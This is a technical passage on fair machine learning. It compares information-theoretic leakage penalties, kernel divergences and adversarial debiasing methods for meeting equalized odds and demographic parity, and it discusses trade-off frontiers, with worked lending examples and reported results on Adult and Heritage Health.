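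where K_Y is the number of labels, K_U the number of possible predictions and K_S the number of groups. With binary variables and a batch of 256, this is 2/512, or about 0.004 nats. As a penalty, this is usually tolerable, and when the formula applies, the developer can subtract it from the reported value. But it is about six times the leakage of 0.00063 nats that would guarantee an equalized odds gap of at most 0.05 with equal groups and labels. Averaging the estimates from many batches reduces the noise but not the bias. For monitoring, the developer should compute one estimate from a large held-out sample. With 20,000 people, the bias is only 0.00005 nats.

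With 20 labels, 20 possible predictions and nine groups, the formula gives 20 × 19 × 8 / 512 = 5.9 nats for the same batch. This is impossible, because the leakage cannot exceed ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The expansion behind the formula assumes that every combination of label, group and prediction occurs many times. Here, 256 people fall into 180 combinations of label and group, an average of 1.4 each, so the batch is too small for the expansion to apply. Many combinations are empty, and the estimator ignores them.

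Xu nevertheless found similar trade-off curves on the occupation data with batches of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and somewhat smoother ones with larger batches. However, the two largest sizes barely differ in practice. The main version of the dataset has 2,576 people, and five-fold cross-validation leaves about 2,060 of them for training, so both sizes cover practically the whole training set.

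Averaging probabilities is also less noisy than counting definite predictions, which may explain why small batches did not fail outright. Xu's proof does not cover this case, but a second-order approximation for binary predictions shows the size of the effect. Within each label, the bias shrinks by the factor

(variance of the predicted probabilities) / ( p̄(1−p̄) ),

where p̄ is their average. If the probabilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, and the bias in a batch of 256 falls from 0.004 to about 0.0007 nats. As the predictions become more confident, the factor approaches 1 and the advantage disappears.

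### Kernel and Cauchy-Schwarz penalties

Kernel methods measure the difference between two groups without estimating information at all. A kernel κ(a,b) gives the similarity of two predictions or codes, for example exp( −‖a−b‖² / (2w²) ), where w is a chosen width. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use three averages over a batch: the similarity within group A, the similarity within group B and the similarity between the groups. Their penalty is

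ln(average within A) + ln(average within B) − 2 ln(average between A and B).

One penalty estimates the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. The older maximum mean discrepancy uses the same three averages of pairwise similarities, without logarithms. If all three averages halve, the squared maximum mean discrepancy halves, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence stays the same. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion instead measures dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. None of these penalties needs an additional network, but computation grows with the square of the batch size because they compare every pair of people.

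Liu and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and they present this as a tighter bound. But a quantity below the Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot bound it from above, so the earlier bounds on the equalized odds gap do not apply to a small Cauchy-Schwarz value. The width w also matters, because differences much smaller than w barely change the kernel's value.

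Their training penalty also compares the groups without regard to the label, so it targets demographic parity. But on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, it reduced the difference in true-positive rates from 8.4 percentage points to about 2.3, while a penalty on I(Ŷ;S) increased the difference to 12.5. The improvement is encouraging, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it. For equalized odds, a developer should compute the three averages separately for repayers and defaulters and add the two penalties. Using Z instead of Ŷ penalizes differences between the groups' codes but doesn't give a leakage in nats.

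### One training step

To maximize I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S|Y), the following step combines the cross-entropy loss, the Gaussian bound with one reference distribution per label, and the contrastive bound.

```
Input:     batch of (x_i, y_i, s_i) for i = 1..B, and weight β
Networks:  encoder, label predictor q(y|z), scorer f(z,x,s,y)
Also train: reference mean m[y] and standard deviation v[y]
            for each label y and each dimension k

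1. Encode each person
     μ_i, σ_i = encoder(x_i)
     ε_i      = random draw from a standard normal distribution
     z_i      = μ_i + σ_i * ε_i

2. Prediction loss
     L = −(1/B) Σ_i ln q(y_i | z_i)

3. Upper bound on I(Z;X|Y)
     R = (1/B) Σ_i Σ_k ½ [ (σ_ik² + (μ_ik − m[y_i]_k)²) / v[y_i]_k²
                           − 1 − ln(σ_ik² / v[y_i]_k²) ]

4. Lower bound on I(Z;X|S,Y)
     for each i:
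       G_i = everyone j in the batch with s_j = s_i and y_j = y_i
       c_i = f(z_i, x_i, s_i, y_i)
             − ln( (1/|G_i|) Σ_{j in G_i} exp f(z_j, x_i, s_i, y_i) )
     C = (1/B) Σ_i c_i

5. Update
     leakage = R − C
     loss    = L + β * leakage
     take one gradient step on loss for all networks, m and v
```

All the networks minimize the same loss, unlike in adversarial training, where two networks have opposing objectives. A better scorer raises C, and better reference distributions lower R, so both tighten the leakage estimate.

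If some combinations of group and label are rare, the developer can draw a fixed number of people from each combination. To keep estimating the same I(Z;S|Y), the developer must then weight each person in the averages in steps 2 to 4 by their combination's true share divided by its share of the batch.

After training, the encoder must keep adding noise when it produces codes for downstream users. If it released the means μ instead, the leakage could exceed the estimate, which applies only to the noisy codes.

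## Using an adversary instead of an information penalty

Adversarial debiasing replaces the leakage penalty with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from the representation. Meanwhile, the developer trains the encoder to keep the label predictable and the group unpredictable. This method needs no reference distribution or contrastive scorer. But the adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on leakage, so failure to predict the group could mean either that the representation is fair or that the adversary is weak.

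### The two networks and their updates

For equalized odds, the adversary q(s|z,y) receives a person's code and true label and outputs a probability for each group. Its cross-entropy loss over a batch is

L_S = −(1/B) Σ ln q(sᵢ | zᵢ, yᵢ).

With L_Y for the loss of the label predictor, each training step has two updates.

1. Hold the encoder fixed and change the adversary's weights to lower L_S.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder and the label predictor to lower L_Y − λL_S.

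The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the size of the reward. After training, the developer discards the adversary. Madras and colleagues alternate the two updates, one of each per batch.

A gradient reversal layer lets the encoder and adversary train in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer to make a network's features look alike across data sources. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, passing the code forward unchanged but multiplying the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. Ordinary gradient descent on L_Y + L_S then updates the adversary to lower L_S and the encoder to raise it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same layer with a multiplier of −1.

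The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion. In the recidivism example in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary for demographic parity receives only the model's logit, which is the score before conversion to a probability. The adversary for equalized odds also receives the true outcome. As with the information penalties, leaving out the true outcome targets marginal leakage, while including it targets conditional leakage.

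### An adversary on the output

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the prediction Ŷ and the true label Y. They use the predicted probability, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. They also changed the predictor's update. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves in the direction opposite to

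g − proj_a g − αa,

where proj_a g is the part of g that points along a.

The projection matters when the two gradients point in similar directions. Take g = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. Without the projection, the expression is (1.75, 1), and a small step of size η lowers the adversary's loss by 1.75η, which helps the adversary. With the projection, the expression is (−0.25, 1), and the step raises the adversary's loss by 0.25η while still lowering the prediction loss by 0.5η.

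Zhang and colleagues prove that if an optimal adversary cannot get its loss below H(S|Y), the predictor satisfies equalized odds. A second proof, about what happens when both networks converge, assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet this assumption.

On Adult, with a logistic regression as the predictor, the method reduced the equalized odds gap between men and women from 0.083 to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The adversary had five trainable numbers, one of which sharpens the predicted probability toward 0 or 1 so that the adversary can respond to the decision after thresholding. This addresses the weakness of penalties on average probabilities, which miss differences in approval rates between groups with equal averages.

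However, the printed formula multiplies every input by the sharpened probability, so the adversary assigns the same group probability to all refused applicants, whatever their label. Adding the label as a separate input would fix this.

### An adversary on the representation

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. Its adversary receives Z and Y, and it uses absolute error in place of cross-entropy. With the groups coded as 0 and 1 and the adversary's output h between them, the adversary maximizes

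2 − Σ (average of |h(z,y) − s|), summed over the four combinations of group and label.

The adversary's objective equals the difference in the average h between the groups among repayers, plus the same difference among defaulters. Any downstream classifier can be turned into such an adversary by guessing group 1, for each label, either for the people the classifier approves or for those it refuses, whichever makes the difference positive. The objective is then the classifier's gap in true-positive rates plus its gap in false-positive rates. The best adversary's objective is at least this large, so it is an upper limit on the summed gap for every classifier on Z.

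The best value the adversary can achieve is the total variation distance between the groups' codes among repayers plus the same distance among defaulters. The earlier bound from leakage limited these distances using Pinsker's inequality, which is often loose. LAFTR's objective estimates them directly.

The argument holds only if the adversary has access to Z. Madras and colleagues note that if the adversary receives only the decision and the label, the method amounts to adding the classifier's own gap to the loss. With the three-code representation from the second section, a lender that approves applicants with middle and high scores has equal error rates in both groups, so an adversary on the output scores zero. An adversary on Z can guess group A for repayers with a middle score, who make up 60% of repayers in group A and 20% in group B. It scores 0.40, which equals the gap that appears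 when the lender starts to approve only applicants with high scores.

Madras and colleagues tested this on Heritage Health, a set of insurance claims and medical records from over 60,000 patients. They trained encoders using an index of mortality risk as the label and age over or under 70 as the sensitive attribute. They then froze each encoder and trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten other labels, each recording whether the patient had filed a claim for a particular condition. The summed gap averaged 0.158 with LAFTR, 0.249 with an adversary on the output, and 0.244 without any fairness term, so the adversary on the output gave no protection on new tasks.

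LAFTR's theorem does not cover those ten labels, because its adversary conditioned on the original label. The improvement is therefore an empirical result, and another method had a smaller gap than LAFTR on three of the ten tasks. LAFTR's encoder also received S as an input.

### Unbalanced groups

Madras and colleagues chose absolute error because they found that cross-entropy can overlook a small group. In their example, 5% of people belong to group 1 and the code is a single bit. The bit is 1 for 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0, a difference of 0.37. Most people whose bit is 1 still belong to group 0, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy gives everyone a probability below one half of belonging to group 1. After thresholding, it guesses group 0 for everyone.

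Thresholding causes most of this failure. The adversary still outputs different probabilities, 0.03 and 0.40, and its loss is 0.032 nats below H(S). The encoder learns from these probabilities, so it receives a signal, although a weak one for such a large difference.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, keep cross-entropy and change the weights. Their method has one adversary for people with a positive label and another for people with a negative label. It also replaces overall error with the balanced error rate (BER), which they define as the sum of the error rates in the two classes, so that for predictions of the label it is the false-positive rate plus the false-negative rate. With Ŝ for an adversary's guess, the encoder and label predictor minimize

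BER(Ŷ, Y) − λ [ BER(Ŝ, S | Y=0) + BER(Ŝ, S | Y=1) ],

while each adversary minimizes its own balanced error. Counts of errors have no useful gradients, so in practice training uses cross-entropy and weights each class by the inverse of its frequency.

The lowest balanced error an adversary can reach is 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups' codes, so before the switch to cross-entropy, this penalty equals LAFTR's up to a constant.

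The weighting also helps with the small groups that make a leakage limit unreliable. If each group counts for half of its label class, the factor π(1−π) in the earlier bound is always 1/4, and

gap in class y ≤ √(2 I_y),

where I_y is now the leakage in the reweighted class. Take the lender that refuses every member of a group making up 0.1% of the class and approves everyone else. The ordinary leakage was 0.008 nats, but the reweighted leakage is 0.693 nats, the maximum. The price is noise, since each member of the small group counts 999 times as much as anyone else.

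### What conditional alignment implies

Exact alignment means that the groups' codes have the same distribution among people with the same label. Zhao and colleagues prove that under exact alignment every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds (see the second section), and they prove three further results about approval and error rates.

- The parity gap is at most the difference in base rates, because it equals that difference times |TPR − FPR|.
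- The two groups' error rates add up to at most 2 BER. Each one is a weighted average of the false-negative and false-positive rates, so neither can exceed their sum.
- The difference in error rates is at most the base-rate difference × BER + 2 × the equalized odds gap. This holds even without alignment.

The equal-error encoder has a parity gap of 0.18, below the limit of 0.30. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%, so its balanced error is 0.40 and the two groups' error rates can differ by at most 0.12. Both groups have an error rate of 20%, because under equalized odds the difference in error rates is the base-rate difference times |FPR − FNR|, which is zero here.

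Removing marginal leakage reduces accuracy more. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that if Z is independent of S, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. In this population, at least one group would have an error rate of 15% or more, however good the data. Equalized odds imposes no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

Balanced error can reduce overall accuracy when one label is rare. Only about a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes, and the method lost considerable accuracy on that dataset. A variant that used balanced error only in the adversaries still reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues credit both the separate adversaries and the cross-entropy loss for the improvement, but the comparison changes both at once, so we can't tell from it whether cross-entropy or absolute error is better.

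### The adversary's loss is a lower bound on leakage

The expected cross-entropy of any adversary splits into two parts:

L_S = H(S|Z,Y) + E[ D( p(s|z,y) ‖ q(s|z,y) ) ].

The first part is the uncertainty about the group that remains for someone who knows the code, the label and the true probabilities. The second is the adversary's shortfall, the extra loss from using wrong probabilities. It cannot be negative, so L_S ≥ H(S|Z,Y). Subtracting both sides from H(S|Y) gives

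H(S|Y) − L_S ≤ H(S|Y) − H(S|Z,Y) = I(Z;S|Y).

In the population of 2,000 borrowers from the second section, H(S|Y) is 0.647 nats. If an adversary reaches a loss of 0.640, the conditional leakage is at least 0.007 nats but could be much higher. With the equal-approval encoder, the leakage is 0.024 nats, so a perfect adversary would reach a loss of 0.623. A developer who treated 0.007 as the true leakage would calculate an upper limit of 0.19 on the equalized odds gap, but the actual gap is 0.225.

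The developer must compare the adversary's loss with H(S|Y), not H(S). H(S) is 0.693 nats here, but an adversary can reach a loss of 0.647 nats from the label alone, and equalized odds permits the 0.046 nats of information that account for the difference. The developer should also measure the loss on people outside the adversary's training data, because the loss on the training data can overstate leakage if the adversary has memorized individuals.

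### Why lowering the bound may not lower the leakage

Rearranging the split above gives

H(S|Y) − L_S = I(Z;S|Y) − (the adversary's shortfall).

The encoder can lower the left-hand side by removing information about the group or by storing it in a form that the adversary decodes incorrectly. The training loss does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose the two groups have equally many repayers. The encoder gives half of group A's repayers the code z = −1, the other half z = +1, and all of group B's repayers z = 0. The code reveals the group completely, so the leakage among repayers is 0.693 nats. But if the adversary is a logistic regression on z, its best fit assigns everyone a probability of one half, because group A's codes are symmetric around group B's, and the estimated leakage is zero. A lender that approves everyone with z above 0.5 then approves half of group A's repayers and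 none of group B's.

Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental problem of adversarial methods. They add that most methods train the adversary for only one or a few gradient steps between encoder updates. In their experiments, merely rescaling some adversarially trained codes made the hidden group easy to predict.

An adversary can still be good enough under either of two conditions, the first being that its shortfall is small. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* proves that if the shortfall for marginal leakage is at most ℓ, the true leakage is at most the estimate plus ℓ. The same holds for conditional leakage. In the lending example, the estimate of 0.007 and the shortfall of 0.017 add up to 0.024. But a developer cannot measure ℓ without knowing p(s|z,y), which would be enough to calculate the leakage directly.

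The other condition is that the downstream classifier is no stronger than the adversary. Suppose the adversary can apply any classifier the bank might use, then assign a separate group probability to each combination of decision and label. With the true frequencies as its probabilities, its loss would be H(S|Ŷ,Y). The best adversary of this kind has a loss L* that is no higher, so

I(Ŷ;S|Y) ≤ H(S|Y) − L*.

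The adversary's estimate is now an upper limit on how much the bank's decisions leak, and the earlier formula turns it into a limit on the equalized odds gap. This holds even if Z contains other information that neither the adversary nor the bank can extract.

The lender's classifier can be stronger than the adversary even when both use simple linear rules. In the example with codes −1, 0 and +1, the lender's decision jumps at 0.5, but the adversary's logistic curve cannot jump from one probability to another there. An adversary that could would reach a loss of 0.477 among repayers and reveal at least 0.216 nats. With LAFTR's absolute error, the adversary only needs to be able to copy the classifier's decision or its opposite for each label. A credit bureau that cannot limit the bank's choice of classifier cannot rely on either version.

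### What adversaries do well

An adversary predicts only one variable, S, which usually has few possible values, so it doesn't need to model a whole applicant file. Its loss also stays well defined for a deterministic encoder, unlike the compression terms. However, Gupta and colleagues found hidden bias particularly often in deterministic codes.

Adversaries also suit sensitive attributes with many values. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* combined nine age ranges and two genders into 18 groups, for which LAFTR's two-group objective is not defined. A binary label would make 36 combinations of group and label. A batch of 256 would then average about seven people per combination, and the contrastive bound could not exceed about 1.95 nats, whereas an adversary with 18 outputs is trained on the whole batch.

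If S is continuous, such as exact age, sorting a batch by group is impossible, but an adversary can still predict S by regression. Zhang and colleagues show that least-squares regression corresponds to a normal distribution with fixed variance, so their argument also applies here. The guarantee again depends on the adversary's strength. If the regression is linear, defeating it rules out only a linear relationship between the model's prediction and S given the label.

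An adversary on the output acts directly on the decision, which helps if nobody else will use the representation. But when S, Y and Ŷ are all discrete, Xu's plug-in estimator can compute the same leakage from frequencies, so the adversary network is unnecessary.

### Why training is unstable

The two networks have opposite objectives, so improving one changes the problem for the other, which can prevent convergence. In a simplified model, let u be the difference between the groups' average codes and w the adversary's slope, and suppose the adversary maximizes uw while the encoder minimizes it. The solution is u = w = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, as with gradient reversal, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is 12 times as large after 500 steps. If they alternate steps, they circle the solution indefinitely. Each time the adversary learns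 which group has the higher codes, the encoder reverses the order. The curvature of real losses can dampen this cycle, but it may not be strong enough.

Gradients can also vanish. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the adversary's logit is the predicted probability minus the true value of S. If the adversary gives a member of group 1 a probability of 0.99, the gradient has a size of only 0.01, so the encoder receives almost no gradient when S is easiest to predict. At a probability of 0.60, the size would be 0.40. With absolute error, the size is h(1−h), where h is the predicted probability. This is small whenever the adversary is confident, even if it is wrong, which may be one reason why Madras and colleagues found absolute error difficult to optimize. An adversary that has learned nothing also gives the encoder no direction for improvement.

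Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "often touchy", because poorly chosen settings quickly made training diverge. Before tuning, their models tended to be closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They found that it helped to raise α with the square root of the number of steps, t, and they shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t to keep training stable. Madras and colleagues attribute uneven results on Adult to the same instability.

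Using an adversary also requires choosing the number of adversary updates per encoder update. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* tried 1, 2, 5 and 10, and concluded that the results were not very sensitive to this number. However, the measured marginal leakage did change, in opposite directions on the two datasets.

| Adversary updates per encoder update | Leakage on Adult (limit 0.10 nats) | Leakage on Heritage Health (limit 0.30 nats) |
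|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

More updates should reduce the adversary's shortfall, but these results give no simple rule for choosing the ratio.

### Methods that combine both approaches

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* limits leakage with both a compression term and adversaries. Only the compression term is a guaranteed upper bound on leakage, but it may contribute little. In an experiment on Adult with several fairness criteria, the compression limit was 10 nats, while a binary attribute can leak at most 0.693 nats, so in practice only the adversaries restricted the leakage.

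The paper's equalized odds version compares the adversary's probabilities with p(s), the overall group shares. This adds I(S;Y), which would be 0.046 nats in the lending example, to the estimate. Comparing the probabilities with p(s|y) instead removes the excess.

*FR-Train* writes its information penalty as an optimization over models that predict the group, and trains one such model, a fairness discriminator, as an adversary. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021) likens this component to adversarial debiasing. To handle corrupted training data, *FR-Train* uses the outputs of a second discriminator to give cleaner examples more weight. The fairness discriminator's value during training is only a lower bound on leakage. *FR-Train* also leaves out one term because it made training less stable.

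Luo and colleagues use one adversary to help train the encoder and a separate one to check it. In their method, FRG, the user sets a maximum gap ε and an allowed failure probability δ.

1. Set aside part of the data, 10% of the training set in their experiments, for a final test.
2. Train an encoder on the rest, subject to a predicted upper limit on the gap. A provisional adversary takes one to ten gradient steps per update, and the method inflates the predicted limit to allow for overfitting.
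3. Freeze the encoder and train a separate adversary to predict S from its codes.
4. Apply this adversary to the held-out people and calculate a confidence limit for the difference in its guesses between the groups. Release the encoder if the limit is at most ε, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The method does not try another encoder on the same held-out data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

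The guarantee covers demographic parity. With probability at least 1−δ, the method does not release an encoder that allows any downstream classifier to exceed a parity gap of ε. This assumes an optimal adversary in step 3, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a trained one. The probability δ accounts for chance in the held-out sample, not for a weak adversary. If the trained adversary finds a gap of 0.05 where a better one would find 0.12, more held-out data only makes the estimate of 0.05 more precise.

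An appendix extends the method to equalized odds when labels for the downstream task are available. It runs the test separately for each label value and allows each test a failure probability of δ/2. The guarantee then applies only to that task's label and needs much more data. On Adult, the held-out set would contain about 2,700 people, including about 900 women, of whom only about 100 have high incomes. With δ = 0.1 and an adversary that assigns half of each group to each side, the upper limit on the parity gap would be about 0.04 even if the measured gap were zero. The corresponding limit on the difference in true-positive rates would be about 0.14, so the test could not certify a maximum gap of 0.08 even for a perfectly fair encoder.

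## Choosing a point on the trade-off

A developer still has to decide how much unfairness to accept. Each value of a setting such as β gives a different representation, and the trade-off frontier is the best predictive performance attainable at each level of unfairness. To find this frontier, the developer trains encoders with a range of settings and discards those that another encoder beats. The developer then picks the encoder with the best predictive performance among those whose equalized odds gap is small enough.

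### Tracing the frontier

1. Write down the largest tolerated gap, the measure of usefulness and the rule for choosing, before looking at any test data.
2. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between encoders and a test set for one final measurement.
3. Train encoders over a wide range of β, with several random seeds for each value.
4. Freeze each encoder, train downstream classifiers on its codes, and measure their usefulness and gap on the validation set.
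5. Discard every dominated model, meaning one that another model beats on both measures or beats on one and equals on the other.
6. Apply the rule from step 1 and measure the chosen encoder on the test set.

The equal-approval encoder from the earlier example would drop out in step 5 because it carries less information about the label than the equal-error encoder (0.139 nats against 0.191) and leaks more.

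Suppose the largest gap we tolerate is 0.05 and a sweep with many seeds gives the following averages. We measure usefulness as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that ignores the data.

| β | TPR − FPR | Equalized odds gap | Standard deviation of the gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
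| 3 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

β = 3 is the best choice judged by averages alone, but the developer will release one encoder, trained from one seed. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 31% of seeds at β = 3 produce a gap above the limit, compared with fewer than 1% at β = 10. The developer can accept the lower usefulness of β = 10, or release a β = 3 encoder whose gap is within the limit on fresh data.

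Gupta and colleagues trained the downstream classifier five times on each representation and reported the average accuracy and the largest parity gap. This summary is sensible because the worst run matters most for fairness. The five runs capture only the variation between classifiers, so a developer should repeat the encoder training as well.

The separate test set matters because a sweep gives many encoders a chance to pass by luck. With 500 repayers from each group in the validation set and true-positive rates near 80%, the measured difference between those rates has a standard error of 0.025. An encoder with a true difference of 0.08 then has about a 12% chance of measuring below 0.05. If 30 such encoders had independent errors, at least one would pass with a probability of 98%. The real probability is lower because they share a validation set, but it is still far above 12% unless their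 errors are almost identical.

The right range of β varies a lot between methods. The settings in Xu's results run from 0.05 to more than a billion, so a developer who borrows a range from another method may miss the useful part of the curve. Gupta and colleagues varied β from 0.005 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005 and then up to 1 in steps of 0.05.

They also shortened the sweep by reusing one model. They trained it for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then changed β by a small step and trained for another 20 epochs, repeating this step 29 times. This took 780 epochs, compared with 6,000 for training 30 models from scratch for 200 epochs each, and the resulting curve was as good as the one from separate training.

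The shortcut was tested on the Adult census data with demographic parity as the target. It only requires an objective with a single multiplier, so it should also work for a penalty on I(Z;S|Y). However, all 30 models descend from the same starting point, so the developer can't use their agreement to judge variation between seeds. Repeating the chain with five seeds takes 3,900 epochs, still fewer than one sweep from scratch.

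### Why the frontier is concave

Xu derives the shape of the frontier between utility, I(Ŷ;Y), and violation, I(Ŷ;S|Y), for predictors that may use both X and S. The best utility cannot fall as the allowed violation rises, because any predictor that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. For deterministic predictors, the frontier can still have jumps and non-concave regions.

Random mixing fills in the dents. Suppose a lender has two predictors and, for each applicant, tosses a coin N that picks the first with probability q. The coin is independent of the applicant's data, and the lender publishes the result. By the chain rule, the utility of the mix is

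I(N,Ŷ;Y) = I(N;Y) + I(Ŷ;Y|N) = 0 + q u₁ + (1−q) u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two predictors. The same calculation given Y shows that the violation of the mix is also the weighted average. The mix therefore lies on the straight line between the two predictors. If one has a violation of 0.004 nats and a utility of 0.150, and the other has 0.020 and 0.200, a fair coin gives 0.012 and 0.175. A third predictor with a violation of 0.012 and a utility of 0.160 is then not worth keeping.

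Xu proves that the best frontier with public coins is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the deterministic frontier. Mixing two predictors is enough to reach any point on this curve or come arbitrarily close to it. Because the curve is concave, each further cut in violation loses at least as much utility as the previous cut of the same size, and how fast the loss grows depends on the data. If cutting the violation from 0.020 to 0.012 nats loses 0.025 nats of utility, cutting it from 0.012 to 0.004 loses at least another 0.025.

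This calculation requires the coin to be public. If the lender keeps it secret, both information quantities can fall below their averages, and the mix may lie off the line. The true- and false-positive rates of a mix, however, are averages whether or not the coin is public. Its equalized odds gap is at most the average of the two gaps, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The frontier of accuracy against the gap is therefore concave even with a secret coin.

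A lender may still have reasons not to randomize. Randomization can give two applicants with identical files different decisions, and an applicant who knows the result of the coin flip may learn that the less fair predictor made the decision. Without randomization, the developer should follow Gupta and colleagues: when the tolerance for unfairness falls between the levels of two trained models, they count only the accuracy of the fairer one.

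Concavity also explains why a sweep over β can skip part of the curve. Maximizing utility minus β times violation always selects a point on the concave curve, so no value of β selects a predictor that lies below it. As β rises, the best predictor jumps across the skipped part, and a finer grid of β values does not fill it in. The developer can mix the predictors on either side or replace β with an explicit limit on leakage.

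### When exact equalized odds has a price

Xu also gives conditions under which a predictor with zero violation can do no better than the best predictor that ignores S:

- X and S are independent given Y.
- Every combination of group and label occurs. (For continuous variables, there is a corresponding condition on probabilities.)

The proof starts with any predictor f(X,S) that satisfies equalized odds and replaces S with a fixed group, say A, for everyone. Nothing changes for members of group A. Among people with the same label, X has the same distribution in both groups, so f(X,A) has the same rates for group B's repayers as for group A's, and likewise for defaulters. The original predictor already had equal rates across groups, so the two predictors have the same rates for each label and therefore the same utility, although f(X,A) never uses the applicant's actual group.

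For example, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, and an applicant's file is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. In group A, the odds of repayment are 1.5 × 2 = 3, a probability of 75%. In group B, they are 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, or 46%. A lender who knows the group and approves everyone above 50% approves this file in group A and refuses it in group B. This makes the lender more accurate but the error rates unequal. Under Xu's conditions, any utility beyond what X supports makes the error rates unequal in this way.

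An encoder that uses only X loses no utility here, because the first condition makes its conditional leakage zero. Equalized odds can also be satisfied without losing utility when X and S are dependent given Y. For example, if an applicant's file completely determines whether the applicant repays, a predictor equal to Y has the highest possible utility and no violation. In another example, from Xu, the label is identical to the group, so a predictor that outputs S is always correct and has zero violation even if X is useless. The second condition excludes this case.

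In real data, the first condition rarely holds exactly, so a predictor based on X alone may still violate equalized odds. Xu suggests using two trained models, one with access to S and one without, to estimate how much utility is lost by removing the violation. Suppose the model with S has a violation of 0.025 nats and a utility of 0.170, and the model without S has a violation of 0.005 nats and a utility of 0.150. The line through these points has a slope of 1, and extending it to zero violation gives a utility of 0.145. If both models lie on the frontier, concavity implies that utility under exact equalized odds is at most 0.145. Trained models usually fall somewhat short of the frontier, so this is a rough diagnostic.

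### Adding demographic parity

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, study what happens when a developer wants equal selection rates as well as equal error rates. A group's selection rate, here its approval rate, is

p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR,

where p is the group's base rate. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's and rearranging gives

selection gap = p_A (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1−p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

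The first two terms contain the differences in error rates. The last contains the predictive signal, TPR − FPR, which measures how differently the lender treats repayers and defaulters.

For the equal-error encoder, the first two terms are zero, and the last gives the same selection gap as before, 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. For the equal-approval encoder, the three terms are −0.06, −0.09 and +0.15. These sum to zero, so the encoder's unequal error rates cancel the selection gap that its signal would otherwise cause.

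If the selection gap and both error-rate differences are zero, the identity reduces to (p_A − p_B) × signal = 0, so the signal must be zero when the base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to whole representations by replacing the rates with averages of kernel features, which can distinguish any two distributions. The result matches the earlier one for zero marginal and conditional leakage.

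Their next theorem covers partial fairness. Let ε be the size of the selection gap and ρ the equalized odds gap. The first two terms of the identity form a weighted average of the error-rate differences, so together they cannot exceed ρ in size. Therefore,

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|,

and this holds in each group.

| | ε | ρ | Limit on the signal | Signal in group A | Signal in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
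| Equal-approval encoder | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Equal-error encoder | 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The limit is stricter when the base rates are further apart. Matsui Smola and Smola report base-rate differences of 0.199 between men and women in Adult and 0.086 between white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. Capping ε + ρ at 0.05 limits the signal to at most 0.25 in Adult and 0.58 in the Californian data.

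A classifier with equal error rates always reaches the limit exactly. A lender can also move down the line by refusing a random share of applicants regardless of their codes. With the equal-error encoder, doing this for half of all applicants lowers the true-positive rate to 0.4 and the false-positive rate to 0.1. It also halves the selection gap to 0.09 and the signal to 0.30, while keeping error rates equal across groups. The frontier of signal against ε + ρ is therefore a straight line up to the largest signal compatible with equal error rates. Beyond that point, its shape depends on the data.

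Matsui Smola and Smola also derive a minimum error. If a classifier has equal error rates across groups and p is the overall base rate,

error ≥ min(p, 1−p) × (1 − ε/|p_A − p_B|).

In the lending example, p is 0.45. With a selection gap of 0.18, the error must be at least 18%, and the actual error is 20%. If a regulator also limited the selection gap to 0.05, at least 37.5% of decisions would be wrong.

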